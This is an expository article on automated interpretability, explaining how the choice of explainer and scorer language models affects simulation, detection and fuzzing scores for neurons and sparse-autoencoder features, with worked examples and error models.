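# How the Choice of Explaining and Scoring Models Changes Automated Interpretability Scores

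## How one language model explains and scores parts of another

Automated interpretability uses language models to study the inside of another language model. One model writes a short description, in plain English, of what a small part of the studied model responds to. A model then uses that description to predict when the part will be active, and the description's score is the accuracy of those predictions. Researchers use these scores to judge individual descriptions and to compare whole models or different ways of dividing a model into parts.

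People used to inspect the parts of neural networks by hand, but this is hard to do for networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, as OpenAI noted when it announced its version of the automated method in 2023. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the announcement, set the pattern that later work still follows. It used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to describe and score the parts of the much smaller GPT-2 XL.

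### Neurons and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, the last of which produces a prediction of the next token. Each layer contains neurons, and each neuron outputs one number per token, called its activation. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023, *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*).

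A neuron would be easy to describe if it responded to one thing only. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and no short description fits them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, start from one hypothesis about the cause: a model may represent more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept a direction that runs across many neurons. To find those directions they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites the model's activations. If $x$ is the list of activations at one token, their SAE computes

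$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c,$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and training sets the values of $M$ and $b$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1 .$$

The first term keeps the rewritten activations $\hat{x}$ close to the originals. The second pushes most entries of $c$ to zero, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Each row of $M$ is a direction, or feature, and the matching entry of $c$ is that feature's activation at the token. An SAE may have tens or hundreds of thousands of features, of which a few dozen are active at any token. Cunningham and colleagues found one feature active only on apostrophes, and others active on apostrophes in particular contexts, such as the one in "don't".

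For the purpose of scoring, neurons and SAE features can be handled alike, since both give one number per token.

### Simulation scoring

The pipeline has three roles. The subject model is the model under study. The explainer is the language model that writes a description, usually called an explanation, from examples of a neuron's or feature's activity. The scorer is the language model that makes predictions from the explanation. A scorer that predicts a value for every token is called a simulator. One model may fill two of the roles. For example, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator.

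In the original procedure, as Lee and colleagues describe it, the OpenAI team passed 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the subject model and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For a given neuron, they picked the five excerpts with its highest activations and showed them to GPT-4 as a list of tokens and activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then received the explanation with excerpts that had not been used to write it, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token. Course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), *Automated Interpretability*, give different figures, with 50,000 excerpts in total and the top 20 picked for each neuron.

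The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the true activations. In the notation of Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, $a_{st}$ is the true activation at token $t$ of excerpt $s$, $\hat{a}_{st}$ is the simulator's prediction, and a bar marks an average over all tokens of all excerpts:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

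To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a feature is active on the word "on" when it introduces a day or a date, and the explainer describes the feature as "days and dates introduced by the word 'on'". The simulator reads this explanation and a six-token sentence.

| Token | They | met | on | Monday | at | noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

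Both rows have a mean of 2. Subtracting it leaves −2, −2, 8, 0, −2, −2 for the true values and −2, −2, 4, 4, −2, −2 for the predictions. The products of the paired deviations are 4, 4, 32, 0, 4 and 4, which sum to 48. The squared deviations sum to 80 for the true values and 48 for the predictions. The score is therefore 48 / √(80 × 48), or about 0.77. The simulator's predictions are high in the right part of the sentence, but they are equal for "on" and "Monday" because the explanation doesn't indicate that the true value is much higher for "on". This lowers the score by about a quarter from its maximum of 1.

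A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true activations, and 0 means that there is no linear relation between them. Scores can also be negative. Among the first five features that Cunningham and colleagues list for one SAE, GPT-4's description "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, while a description about the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55. Multiplying every prediction by ten doesn't change the correlation, so the units of the predictions don't matter.

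The choice of text affects the score. Atkinson and Feucht explain that neurons are rarely active, so a few random excerpts may contain almost no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mix of excerpts with the neuron's highest activations and random excerpts. Later authors call this "top-and-random" scoring, and it became the usual practice. It gives higher scores than random text alone. Even so, OpenAI conceded that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

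The same team also used a more direct test than correlation, called ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the subject model ran, and measured how much the model's output changed. Ablation scoring took a lot of compute, so they used correlation for most of the work after finding that it tracked the ablation score reasonably well.

### Detection and fuzzing

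With SAEs, scoring methods had to handle millions of features, each inactive on nearly all text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that an explanation of such a feature should work as a yes-or-no classifier that separates text where the feature is active from text where it is not, since the active contexts make up less than 0.01 per cent of the total. They consider predicting the exact strength of each activation less important. Their two main scores, detection and fuzzing, are based on this view. Both first appeared in a July 2024 post by EleutherAI, the research group to which most of the team belongs, and both cost much less to run than simulation.

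In detection the scorer sees the explanation and a whole passage, and answers 1 if it judges that the feature is active somewhere in the passage and 0 if not. For the invented feature an item might be:

> The committee will publish its report on Thursday, after the vote.

The right answer is 1. It would be 0 for a passage drawn at random from text that doesn't activate the feature, such as a line from a recipe.

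In fuzzing the passage arrives with some tokens already marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are right:

> The committee will publish its report «on» Thursday, after the vote.

The right answer here is again 1. If the mark were on "committee" instead, it would be 0. Under the instructions from Paulo and colleagues, an item counts as correct only if every marked token fits the explanation. Pipelines differ in where they put the wrong marks. EleutherAI's original version puts them on inactive tokens in passages where the feature is active on other tokens, while the stored runs that Chen examined put them in passages where the feature is not active at all.

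EleutherAI drew 50 activating passages and 20 others for each feature in detection, and used 50 rightly marked and 20 wrongly marked passages in fuzzing. With such lopsided numbers plain accuracy misleads: a scorer that answered 1 every time would be right on 50 items of 70, or 71 per cent, without having read anything. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on the two kinds of item:

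$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{correct 1s}}{\text{items whose answer is 1}} + \frac{\text{correct 0s}}{\text{items whose answer is 0}}\right)$$

The scorer that always answers 1 now gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as guessing. Balanced accuracy equals plain accuracy when there are as many activating as non-activating examples, as when Paulo and colleagues compare methods using 100 of each. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) instead reports detection and fuzzing as the area under a curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive item receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing also gives an AUC of 0.5, but AUC and balanced accuracy are not interchangeable.

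Now suppose that the explainer had written something cruder for the same feature, just "the word 'on'". A scorer working from it might return these verdicts:

| | Correct 1s | Correct 0s | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 45 of 50 | 14 of 20 | (0.90 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.80 |
| Fuzzing | 45 of 50 | 20 of 20 | (0.90 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.95 |

Because "on" is a common word, six of the twenty random passages contain it in some other use ("on the table"), and the scorer wrongly accepts them. Fuzzing doesn't reveal this flaw, because "on" is always marked in the correct examples and never in the incorrect ones. An explanation can therefore score very well on fuzzing with the right token and the wrong context. Paulo and colleagues report a real case, a feature of Google's Gemma 2 9B that is mostly active on the word "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its explanation was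 a vague description of verbs that link a subject to further information. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing.

Detection has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't test whether an explanation identifies the active token. If the explainer had written "names of days", the scorer would still have picked out most of the right passages, although the feature responds mainly to the word before the name. Detection also doesn't reliably catch an explanation that is too broad. If the feature had responded to a rare word only in certain contexts, twenty random passages would almost certainly not have contained that word, so an explanation that named the word and ignored the context would not have scored lower for it.

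Simulation requires the most detail, and its scores can differ widely from fuzzing scores. The explanation for another Gemma feature describes web addresses that contain query parameters. It scores 0.97 on fuzzing, where the scorer only has to notice whether the marks fall on a link, and 0.19 on simulation, where the simulator must work out which parts of the link are active. But simulation can also give a high score to an incomplete explanation. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given the explanation "the word 'stop'" could mark every "stop" as active and still reach a high correlation.

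### The models behind the number

All of these scores depend on two language models, the explainer and the simulator, and changing either can change the score. For example, a different simulator might interpret the phrase "introduced by the word 'on'" in the first explanation to mean that only "on" is active. For the same feature and six-token sentence, it would then predict 6 for "on" and 0 for every other token. The sum of products would still be 48, but the squared deviations of the predictions would now add up to 30, so the score would be 48 / √(80 × 30), or about 0.98 instead of 0.77. A different explainer could also have changed the score by wording the explanation differently.

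Real evaluators differ in the same way. Paulo and colleagues found that larger explainers raise scores and smaller scorers lower them. An explainer and a simulator can also produce a high score by making the same mistake, so *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) recommends using different models for the two roles. And researchers cannot always keep the same evaluators. Within months of the original paper, Lee and colleagues had to replace GPT-4 as simulator with a version of GPT-3.5 because OpenAI's interface did not provide the token probabilities that the method needs.

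A published score therefore depends on the subject model's feature, the explainer's description of it, and the scorer's interpretation of that description. If a later study reports lower scores for a larger subject model but also uses a newer explainer or a cheaper scorer, readers can't tell from the scores alone how much of the drop is due to the subject model.

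## Why a score cannot by itself separate the subject model from its evaluators

A sum of effects is a standard way to write how a mean score depends on its three models, with extra terms for how well they suit one another. Let $y_{ijk}$ be the mean score over many features when explainer $j$ describes subject model $i$ and scorer $k$ works from the descriptions. Then

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + S_i + E_j + R_k + (SE)_{ij} + (SR)_{ik} + (ER)_{jk} + (SER)_{ijk}$$

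Here $\mu$ is an overall average, and $S_i$, $E_j$ and $R_k$ are the amounts by which the subject, explainer and scorer raise or lower the score relative to that average. The bracketed terms are interactions. For example, $(SE)_{ij}$ matters if a cheap explainer describes a small subject's features as well as an expensive one does, but describes a large subject's features worse. $(ER)_{jk}$ matters if one explainer writes long descriptions and one scorer handles long descriptions badly.

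Now suppose that a later study replaces all three models. The difference between the two mean scores is

$$y_{222} - y_{111} = (S_2 - S_1) + (E_2 - E_1) + (R_2 - R_1) + \Delta I,$$

where $\Delta I$ collects the changes in the four interaction terms. The studies supply the number on the left. Readers who want to know about the subject models need $S_2 - S_1$, and nothing in the two published scores fixes it. Take an invented case in which the earlier study reports 0.80 for a small subject and the later one reports 0.74 for a large subject, using a newer explainer and a cheaper scorer. All three rows below fit the drop of 0.06 exactly.

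| Subject | Explainer | Scorer | Interactions | Total (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 0 | +0.03 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.06 |
| +0.04 | +0.03 | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.06 |

The large subject really is harder to explain in the top row and easier to explain in the bottom row. Scoring more features would make the two means more precise but wouldn't help choose between the rows. A third study with a third subject and another new pair of evaluators wouldn't help either, because it would add one more difference and at least three more unknowns.

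Changing one model at a time shows the effect of that change while the other two models stay fixed, though the effect might differ with other models in those roles. Bills and colleagues did this in separate experiments, varying the sizes of the explainer, the simulator and the subject. With two candidates for each role, estimating every term in the sum requires all eight combinations. Two studies that use different models in every role cover two of these, and rescoring a sample from the earlier study with the later study's evaluators would add a third.

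Real pipelines have more terms than these. Van der Ben and colleagues split the variance of scores among the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer, the phrasing of the explanation and the type of SAE. Gemini Flash did all their scoring, so their analysis has no scorer term. In *FADE*, a framework for evaluating descriptions, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) attribute the high variance of their results to features that are inherently hard to interpret, which correspond to the subject, and to poor descriptions, which correspond to the explainer.

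### Scorer errors in detection and fuzzing

The scorer's term has a simple form if its mistakes are random. A perfect reader would apply an explanation to every item exactly as written, so it would still get items wrong when the explanation is wrong. Given the explanation "the word 'on'", for instance, it might wrongly accept a passage containing "on the table". Let $h$ be the perfect reader's success rate on items whose answer is 1, and $c$ its success rate on items whose answer is 0. Its balanced accuracy, $b = (h + c)/2$, measures the explanation alone because the reader adds no errors of its own.

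A real scorer makes mistakes in reading. Suppose that it flips each of the perfect reader's verdicts with probability $e$, whatever the right answer is. It then succeeds on an item in two ways: the perfect reader was right and no flip occurred, or the perfect reader was wrong and a flip corrected the error. The success rate on items whose answer is 1 becomes

$$h(1-e) + (1-h)e = e + h(1-2e),$$

and the other rate becomes $e + c(1-2e)$ in the same way. Their average is

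$$\text{observed score} = e + b(1-2e) = 0.5 + (b - 0.5)(1-2e).$$

*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) uses the same algebra for a related problem, in which random flips corrupt training labels. The corrupted probability of a label is $(1-2\rho)$ times the clean probability, plus the flip rate $\rho$.

Flips pull the score towards 0.5 and can reverse a comparison between two studies. In an invented example, one study's explanations have $b = 0.90$ and its scorer errs on 10 per cent of items, so its score is 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.82. Another study's explanations are worse, with $b = 0.85$, but its scorer errs on only 2 per cent of items, so its score is higher, at 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.96 = 0.836.

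Working backwards from a published score is no easier. If the score is 0.82 and the scorer's error rate is unknown, all of the following are possible.

| Invented error rate $e$ | Implied $b$ when the observed score is 0.82 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.18 | 1.00 |

Flawless explanations read by a scorer that misreads almost one item in five could get the same score as mediocre explanations read by a flawless scorer. Scorer errors pull scores towards 0.5, so they also raise scores that would otherwise fall below it. For example, an explanation so misleading that it would get 0.40 from a flawless scorer gets 0.42 from one with an error rate of $e = 0.10$.

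A single flip rate is a simplification. Puri and colleagues compared several models' ratings of text samples with GPT-4o's, and agreement varied both between models and between samples that clearly contained the described concept and samples that lacked it. But balanced accuracy copes well with this particular complication. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the scorer accepts an item that the perfect reader accepts, and $q_0$ the chance that it rejects an item that the perfect reader rejects. Repeating the derivation with two rates gives

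$$\text{observed score} = 0.5 + (b - 0.5)J, \qquad J = q_1 + q_0 - 1.$$

$J$ is Youden's index, a standard summary of a test's quality. It is 1 for a perfect scorer, 0 for a scorer whose verdicts are unrelated to the explanation, and $1 - 2e$ when both kinds of error occur at rate $e$. Two scorers with the same $J$ shrink the score equally, even if one accepts too readily and the other rejects too readily.

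The formula assumes that mistakes in reading are unrelated to the right answer, which may not be true. A scorer that rejects "on the table" under the explanation "the word 'on'" has misread the explanation, but its verdict about the feature is correct. Enough mistakes like this could raise a score above $b$.

People who use language models to grade other models' answers face a similar problem, but they can correct for it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the share of answers that the grader accepts as $p = J\theta + (1 - q_0)$, where $\theta$ is the true share of correct answers, $q_1$ is the share of right answers the grader accepts, $q_0$ is the share of wrong answers it rejects, and $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$. Solving for $\theta$ removes the bias, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that this adjustment is exact when $q_1$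 and $q_0$ are known. Its example is a grader that accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones. Such a grader would report 0.60 for a model whose true accuracy is 0.50, and 0.84 for one whose true accuracy is 0.90.

Applying the correction to automated interpretability requires data that the pipeline does not have. The pipeline records the true activations, so it can count the scorer's wrong predictions, but it cannot determine which of them a perfect reader would also have made. People would have to read the explanations and judge the same items as the scorer, and their answers would stand in for the perfect reader's.

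### Noise in simulation scores

Correlation shrinks too. Write the simulator's prediction as $\hat{a} = p + n$, where $p$ is what a perfect reader would predict and $n$ is random noise, unrelated to both $p$ and the true activation $a$. The noise adds nothing on average to the product of paired deviations, which is the top of the correlation formula. It does increase the spread of the predictions, which is in the bottom. Therefore

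$$r(a, \hat{a}) = r(a, p)\,\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_n^2}},$$

where $\sigma_p^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$ are the variances of the perfect reader's predictions and of the noise. Statisticians call this attenuation. It can reverse a comparison just as flips can. In an invented example, explanations worth 0.70 to a perfect reader score about 0.63 if the noise variance is a quarter of $\sigma_p^2$. Explanations worth 0.65 score slightly more, 0.634 against 0.626, if the noise variance is only a twentieth.

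Correlation ignores the scale of the predictions and any constant added to all of them, as Chen proves, so a simulator whose predictions are all too high by the same amount is not penalized. But squeezing the high values together will in general change the score, even if the simulator keeps the tokens in the right order.

Random errors are especially damaging when the concept is rare. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used correlation to score explanations of neurons in vision models, based on people's judgments of whether a described concept appeared in an image. The raters were wrong about 13 per cent of the time. Suppose a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images. At that error rate, a rater would correctly mark 87 of the 100 but also wrongly mark 1,287 of the other 9,900, so false positives would outnumber true positives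 by almost fifteen to one.

An idealised case shows how much rater error matters. Suppose a neuron is on when the concept is present and off otherwise, and the explanation is perfect. If the concept is present in a share $p$ of items and the rater mislabels each item with probability $e$, the rater marks a share $q = p(1-2e) + e$ as containing the concept, and the correlation between marks and activations is $(1-2e)\sqrt{p(1-p)/(q(1-q))}$.

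| Score of a perfect explanation | $e = 0.02$ (invented) | $e = 0.13$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, concept in 10% of items | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Correlation, concept in 1% of items | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Balanced accuracy, either share | 0.98 | 0.87 |

Correlation changes with how rarely a feature is active, but balanced accuracy doesn't, because it gives equal weight to accuracy on active and inactive items. Two subject models with equally good explanations and the same scorer error rate could therefore get very different correlations only because one model's features are active less often in the scoring text.

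### Why fixed evaluators are not neutral

An obvious remedy is to use the same explainer and scorer for every subject. In the sum of effects, $E$, $R$ and $(ER)$ then cancel. The interactions that involve the subject remain, and what the study measures is

$$(S_2 - S_1) + \text{changes in } (SE),\ (SR) \text{ and } (SER).$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a small and a large subject have equally good explanations, with $b = 0.90$ for both. The large subject's features concern more specialised things, such as steps in a proof, so scorers misread their explanations more often. A weak scorer has an error rate of 0.05 for the small subject and 0.20 for the large one, while a strong scorer has rates of 0.02 and 0.04.

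| Fixed scorer (invented) | Small subject | Large subject | Apparent effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.86 | 0.74 | −0.12 |
| Strong | 0.884 | 0.868 | −0.016 |
| Perfect reader | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Both studies kept their scorer fixed, and both would report that the large subject is less interpretable than the small one, even though the explanations for the two subjects are equally good. Their estimates of the gap differ by a factor of more than seven. A fixed explainer can cause the same problem earlier, when the explanations are written. If it misses the specialised pattern in the examples, the large subject's explanations will be worse, and even a perfect scorer will show a gap that a stronger explainer might have closed.

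A similar problem occurs when language models grade exam answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3's true accuracy was higher by 0.048. Two language models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, each graded both systems' answers. The raw grades put Gemma 3 behind by 0.127 under Mistral Large and by 0.115 under Gemma 4 31B, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. Both graders were much worse at assessing Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.094 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.382 on Qwen's, while Gemma 4 31B had 0.181 and 0.528.

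Correcting both systems' grades with one shared pair of error rates made the result worse, putting Gemma behind by 0.330 and 0.218. Calibrating each system separately, with a method that combines human-labelled answers and the grader's verdicts, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 0.149 and 0.137, about three times its true lead.

Part of this bias would not arise in detection or fuzzing. A grader that is lenient towards one system raises that system's share of accepted answers through the term $1 - q_0$, which balanced accuracy does not contain. But both measures depend on $J$. If a detection scorer had Mistral Large's two values of $J$ for two subject models, explanations with a hypothetical $b$ of 0.90 would score 0.54 for one subject and 0.65 for the other.

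### When a ranking under one scorer is enough

A researcher might reply that nobody needs the exact values. If the aim is to find out which subject has the better explanations, a common scorer may shrink all the scores but leave their order alone. For balanced accuracy this is correct if the scorer has the same error rate for everything it compares, and that rate is below one half. The observed difference is then

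$$(1-2e)(b_1 - b_2),$$

which has the same sign as $b_1 - b_2$. At $e = 0.5$ every score is 0.5, and above that the order turns upside down. The two kinds of error needn't be equally common, provided that $J$ is constant and positive.

Research on noisy training labels has arrived at similar conditions. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives a guarantee that covers any pair of classifiers and any data, but only if the noise is symmetric, has the same rate everywhere and, with two classes, stays below one half. Balanced error, which is one minus balanced accuracy, tolerates more kinds of noise. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) cites a proof by Menon and colleagues that balanced error is the only measure built from the two error rates for which the best classifier on noisy data is also the best on clean data, whatever the proportions of noise.

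Even a constant error rate makes differences between explanations harder to detect, because it shrinks the gaps between their scores. If $e$ were 0.20, for example, explanations with $b = 0.90$ and $b = 0.85$ would score 0.74 and 0.71, reducing the gap from 0.05 to 0.03. If hit and rejection rates are equal within each study, detecting the smaller gap with the same confidence takes about five times as many items.

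The larger difficulty is that the same scorer can have different error rates on different sets of explanations. Suppose that it errs on 5 per cent of items for explanations with $b = 0.85$, which therefore score 0.815. Explanations with $b = 0.90$ will score lower than that if the scorer's error rate on them exceeds about 10.6 per cent, a difference of less than six percentage points. The difference might come from the subject matter, as in the example of the two subject models, or from the way the explanations are written. "Days and dates introduced by the word 'on'" is a better explanation than "the word 'on'", but it's also harder to apply. Suppose, for illustration, that $b$ is 0.95 for the detailed explanation and 0.80 for the crude one. If a small scorer misapplied the detailed one 20 per cent of the time and the crude one 1 per cent of the time, the detailed one would score 0.77 and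 the crude one 0.794.

Checking the ranking with a second scorer helps less than one might expect, because scorers that do poorly on the same material tend to produce the same wrong ranking. Both scorers in the invented example ranked the small subject model above the large one when the two were equal, and both of Fiedler's graders ranked the wrong system higher.

The conditions are stricter still for simulation. The shrinking factor depends on the ratio of noise to signal, which varies with how rarely a feature is active, even if the simulator's error rate stays the same. With an error rate of 0.02, a perfect explanation of a feature active on 1 per cent of items scores 0.56, and a flawed explanation of a more common feature could easily score higher.

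### Two things a score might measure

How serious this is depends on the purpose of the score. One purpose is to measure a property of the subject model. Paulo and Belrose (2025) want such a measurement in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, and object that the usual method makes it hard to separate the interpretability of the features from the writing and scoring of explanations. They call a feature interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell examples that activate it from those that don't. This definition makes interpretability relative to human readers, who stay roughly the same from one study to the next, unlike language models.

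One test omits the explanation. An evaluator sees five passages, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. This removes the explainer's effect on the score, but the evaluator's own ability still affects it. Humans averaged 65 per cent, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 27 per cent, not far above the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

The other purpose is to find out how well people can explain a model with the best tools available at the time. OpenAI had this purpose in mind in 2023 when it said a promising aspect of its approach was that it "scales with the pace of AI development", and it expected explanations to improve as models became more intelligent. For this purpose, a new explainer is part of the progress being studied. If an early study and a later one each use the best evaluators of their time, the whole difference between their scores is informative,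 and there is no need to divide it between the subject model and the evaluators.

OpenAI reported that its automated interpretability technique worked poorly for larger models, "possibly because later layers are harder to explain". This attributes the low scores to the subject models, but the scores would also have been lower if the explainer or simulator had handled larger models' neurons less well.

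Even for the second purpose, some changes of evaluator cause problems. A team that switches to a cheaper scorer to save money is no longer measuring what the best tools can do. A better scorer can also raise the score when the explanations haven't improved. For example, with $b$ fixed at an invented 0.90, cutting the error rate from 0.10 to 0.02 raises the score from 0.82 to 0.884. OpenAI's forecast was about explanations, so such a rise would not confirm it.

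## What happens when only the explainer is changed

When two explainers describe the same features and one scorer tests both sets of descriptions, the subject and scorer terms cancel out of the difference in mean scores:

$$y_{i2k} - y_{i1k} = (E_2 - E_1) + \text{changes in } (SE),\ (ER) \text{ and } (SER).$$

Because of the interaction terms, the difference applies only to the subject and scorer in the experiment.

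### Larger explainers and human ones

Bills and colleagues found in 2023 that the average simulation score rose with the explainer's capabilities, but that GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. Their announcement gives no scores for individual explainers and doesn't specify whether GPT-4, their usual simulator, scored all of them. Scores also depend on the procedure used to produce explanations. The team raised scores with the same explainer by having GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples to its own explanation, then revise the explanation based on the neuron's activations on them.

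In 2024 EleutherAI compared explainers of different sizes on 350 features from SAEs trained on GPT-2, with Llama 3 70B as the default scorer. Better models wrote better explanations. One member of the team also wrote explanations for 35 features, too few for a precise comparison. EleutherAI added that people don't always write with fuzzing and detection in mind, and that explanations people find good might need a different kind of score.

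Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with a testbed of more than 500 features. The median scores were as follows.

| Source of the explanation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (another feature's) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
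| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

For the embedding score, a small encoder model turns the explanation and each passage into vectors. The score is the AUC for predicting which passages activate the feature from how similar their vectors are to the explanation's. The human explanations and all the simulation scores cover only 100 features. The subject model is almost certainly Gemma 2 9B, because the row for Llama 70B matches the scores the paper gives elsewhere for an SAE trained on Gemma 2 9B.

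Replacing the 8B explainer with the 70B one raises the fuzzing score by 0.06 and the detection score by 0.04. Replacing the 70B explainer with Claude raises one score by 0.01 and lowers the other by the same amount. Paulo and colleagues warn that Claude's explanations might have been better with a prompt tuned for it.

It is less clear that the scorer stayed fixed. Llama 3.1 70B did the scoring in most of the paper's similar experiments, but the paper doesn't name the scorer for this one. The fuzzing and detection results for Llama 8B as explainer, including the upper and lower quartiles, are also identical to those in a separate comparison where Llama 8B is the scorer. This may be a coincidence, or one set of results may have ended up in both tables, in which case the tables can't show whether the explainer or the scorer caused the drop of 0.06.

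The embedding scores avoid the problem, since no language model reads the explanation and answers questions about it. The 8B explainer scores 0.03 lower than the 70B one on this measure too. So the explainer probably does affect scores, though the size of its effect on fuzzing is uncertain.

The comparison with human explanations is also imprecise. The middle half of the fuzzing scores spans about 0.19 for both Llama 70B's explanations and the human ones. If the scores are roughly normal and the two samples are independent, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference between the medians is about 0.04. So the human explanations could be somewhat better or worse than the model's on fuzzing without the experiment detecting it.

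Changing the examples in the explainer's prompt can also produce differences of this size. The median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.73 when the prompt contained 10 examples instead of 40. Examples drawn only from a feature's highest activations gave 0.73, against 0.77 for examples drawn from its whole range. The effect on a single feature can be much larger. One feature is active on "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy". Given only the highest activations, the explainer described just the idea of a buffer, and its explanation scored 0.80 on fuzzing. Given examples from the whole range, it also mentioned the other words, and the explanation scored 0.95. For a feature concerned with food, the explanation based on the highest activations scored higher, at 0.89 against 0.57. A difference in sampling rules between two studies could therefore affect scores more than a difference in explainers.

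### A wider range of explainers

Puri and colleagues compared six explainers with FADE, which uses its own scores. Clarity measures how well the feature's activations separate ordinary text from new passages that an evaluating model writes from the description. For responsiveness and purity, the evaluator rates natural passages for the presence of the described concept. Responsiveness measures whether passages with the concept activate the feature more strongly than those without it, and purity measures how consistently the strongest activations occur on passages with the concept.

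The experiments used about 1,000 features from one layer. The values match those for an SAE with about 16,000 features trained on Gemma 2 2B. The evaluator was GPT-4o mini, the paper's default when it names no other.

| Explainer | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
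| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The largest gap is between the 1B and 3B models, partly because the 1B model often failed to answer in the required format. The gains above 3B are modest. A fourth score, faithfulness, measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the subject model produce more text about the concept. It ranged only from 0.15 to 0.19 across the five larger explainers, with Llama 70B scoring highest.

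The two OpenAI explainers have the highest clarity scores, and GPT-4o mini, also an OpenAI model, wrote the passages that clarity depends on. It may work better from descriptions by closely related models. Repeating the comparison with a Llama evaluator would show whether this $(ER)$ interaction exists.

### Whether the gains level off

Paulo and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a larger explainer tends to level off. Their fuzzing and detection scores show this pattern, but other scores don't. On embedding, Claude's lead over Llama 70B is as large as Llama 70B's lead over the 8B model. In Puri and colleagues' results, GPT-4o's clarity is 0.07 above Llama 70B's, which is only 0.04 above the 8B model's.

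A scorer's mistakes could cause a plateau, but if $J$ is the same for all features, they don't put the ceiling at the median fuzzing score of 0.76. Under the error model described earlier, the observed score is $0.5 + (b - 0.5)J$, so the highest possible score, for a flawless explanation with $b = 1$, is $0.5 + 0.5J$. A ceiling of 0.76 would require a $J$ of 0.52. But a quarter of Llama 70B's explanations scored 0.86 or more, which requires a $J$ of at least 0.72. A median of 0.76 then corresponds to a true $b$ of between 0.76 and 0.86, so the typical explanation could still improve in ways the scorer could detect. The argument fails if the scorer is much worse at reading explanations of the harder features, which is quite possible.

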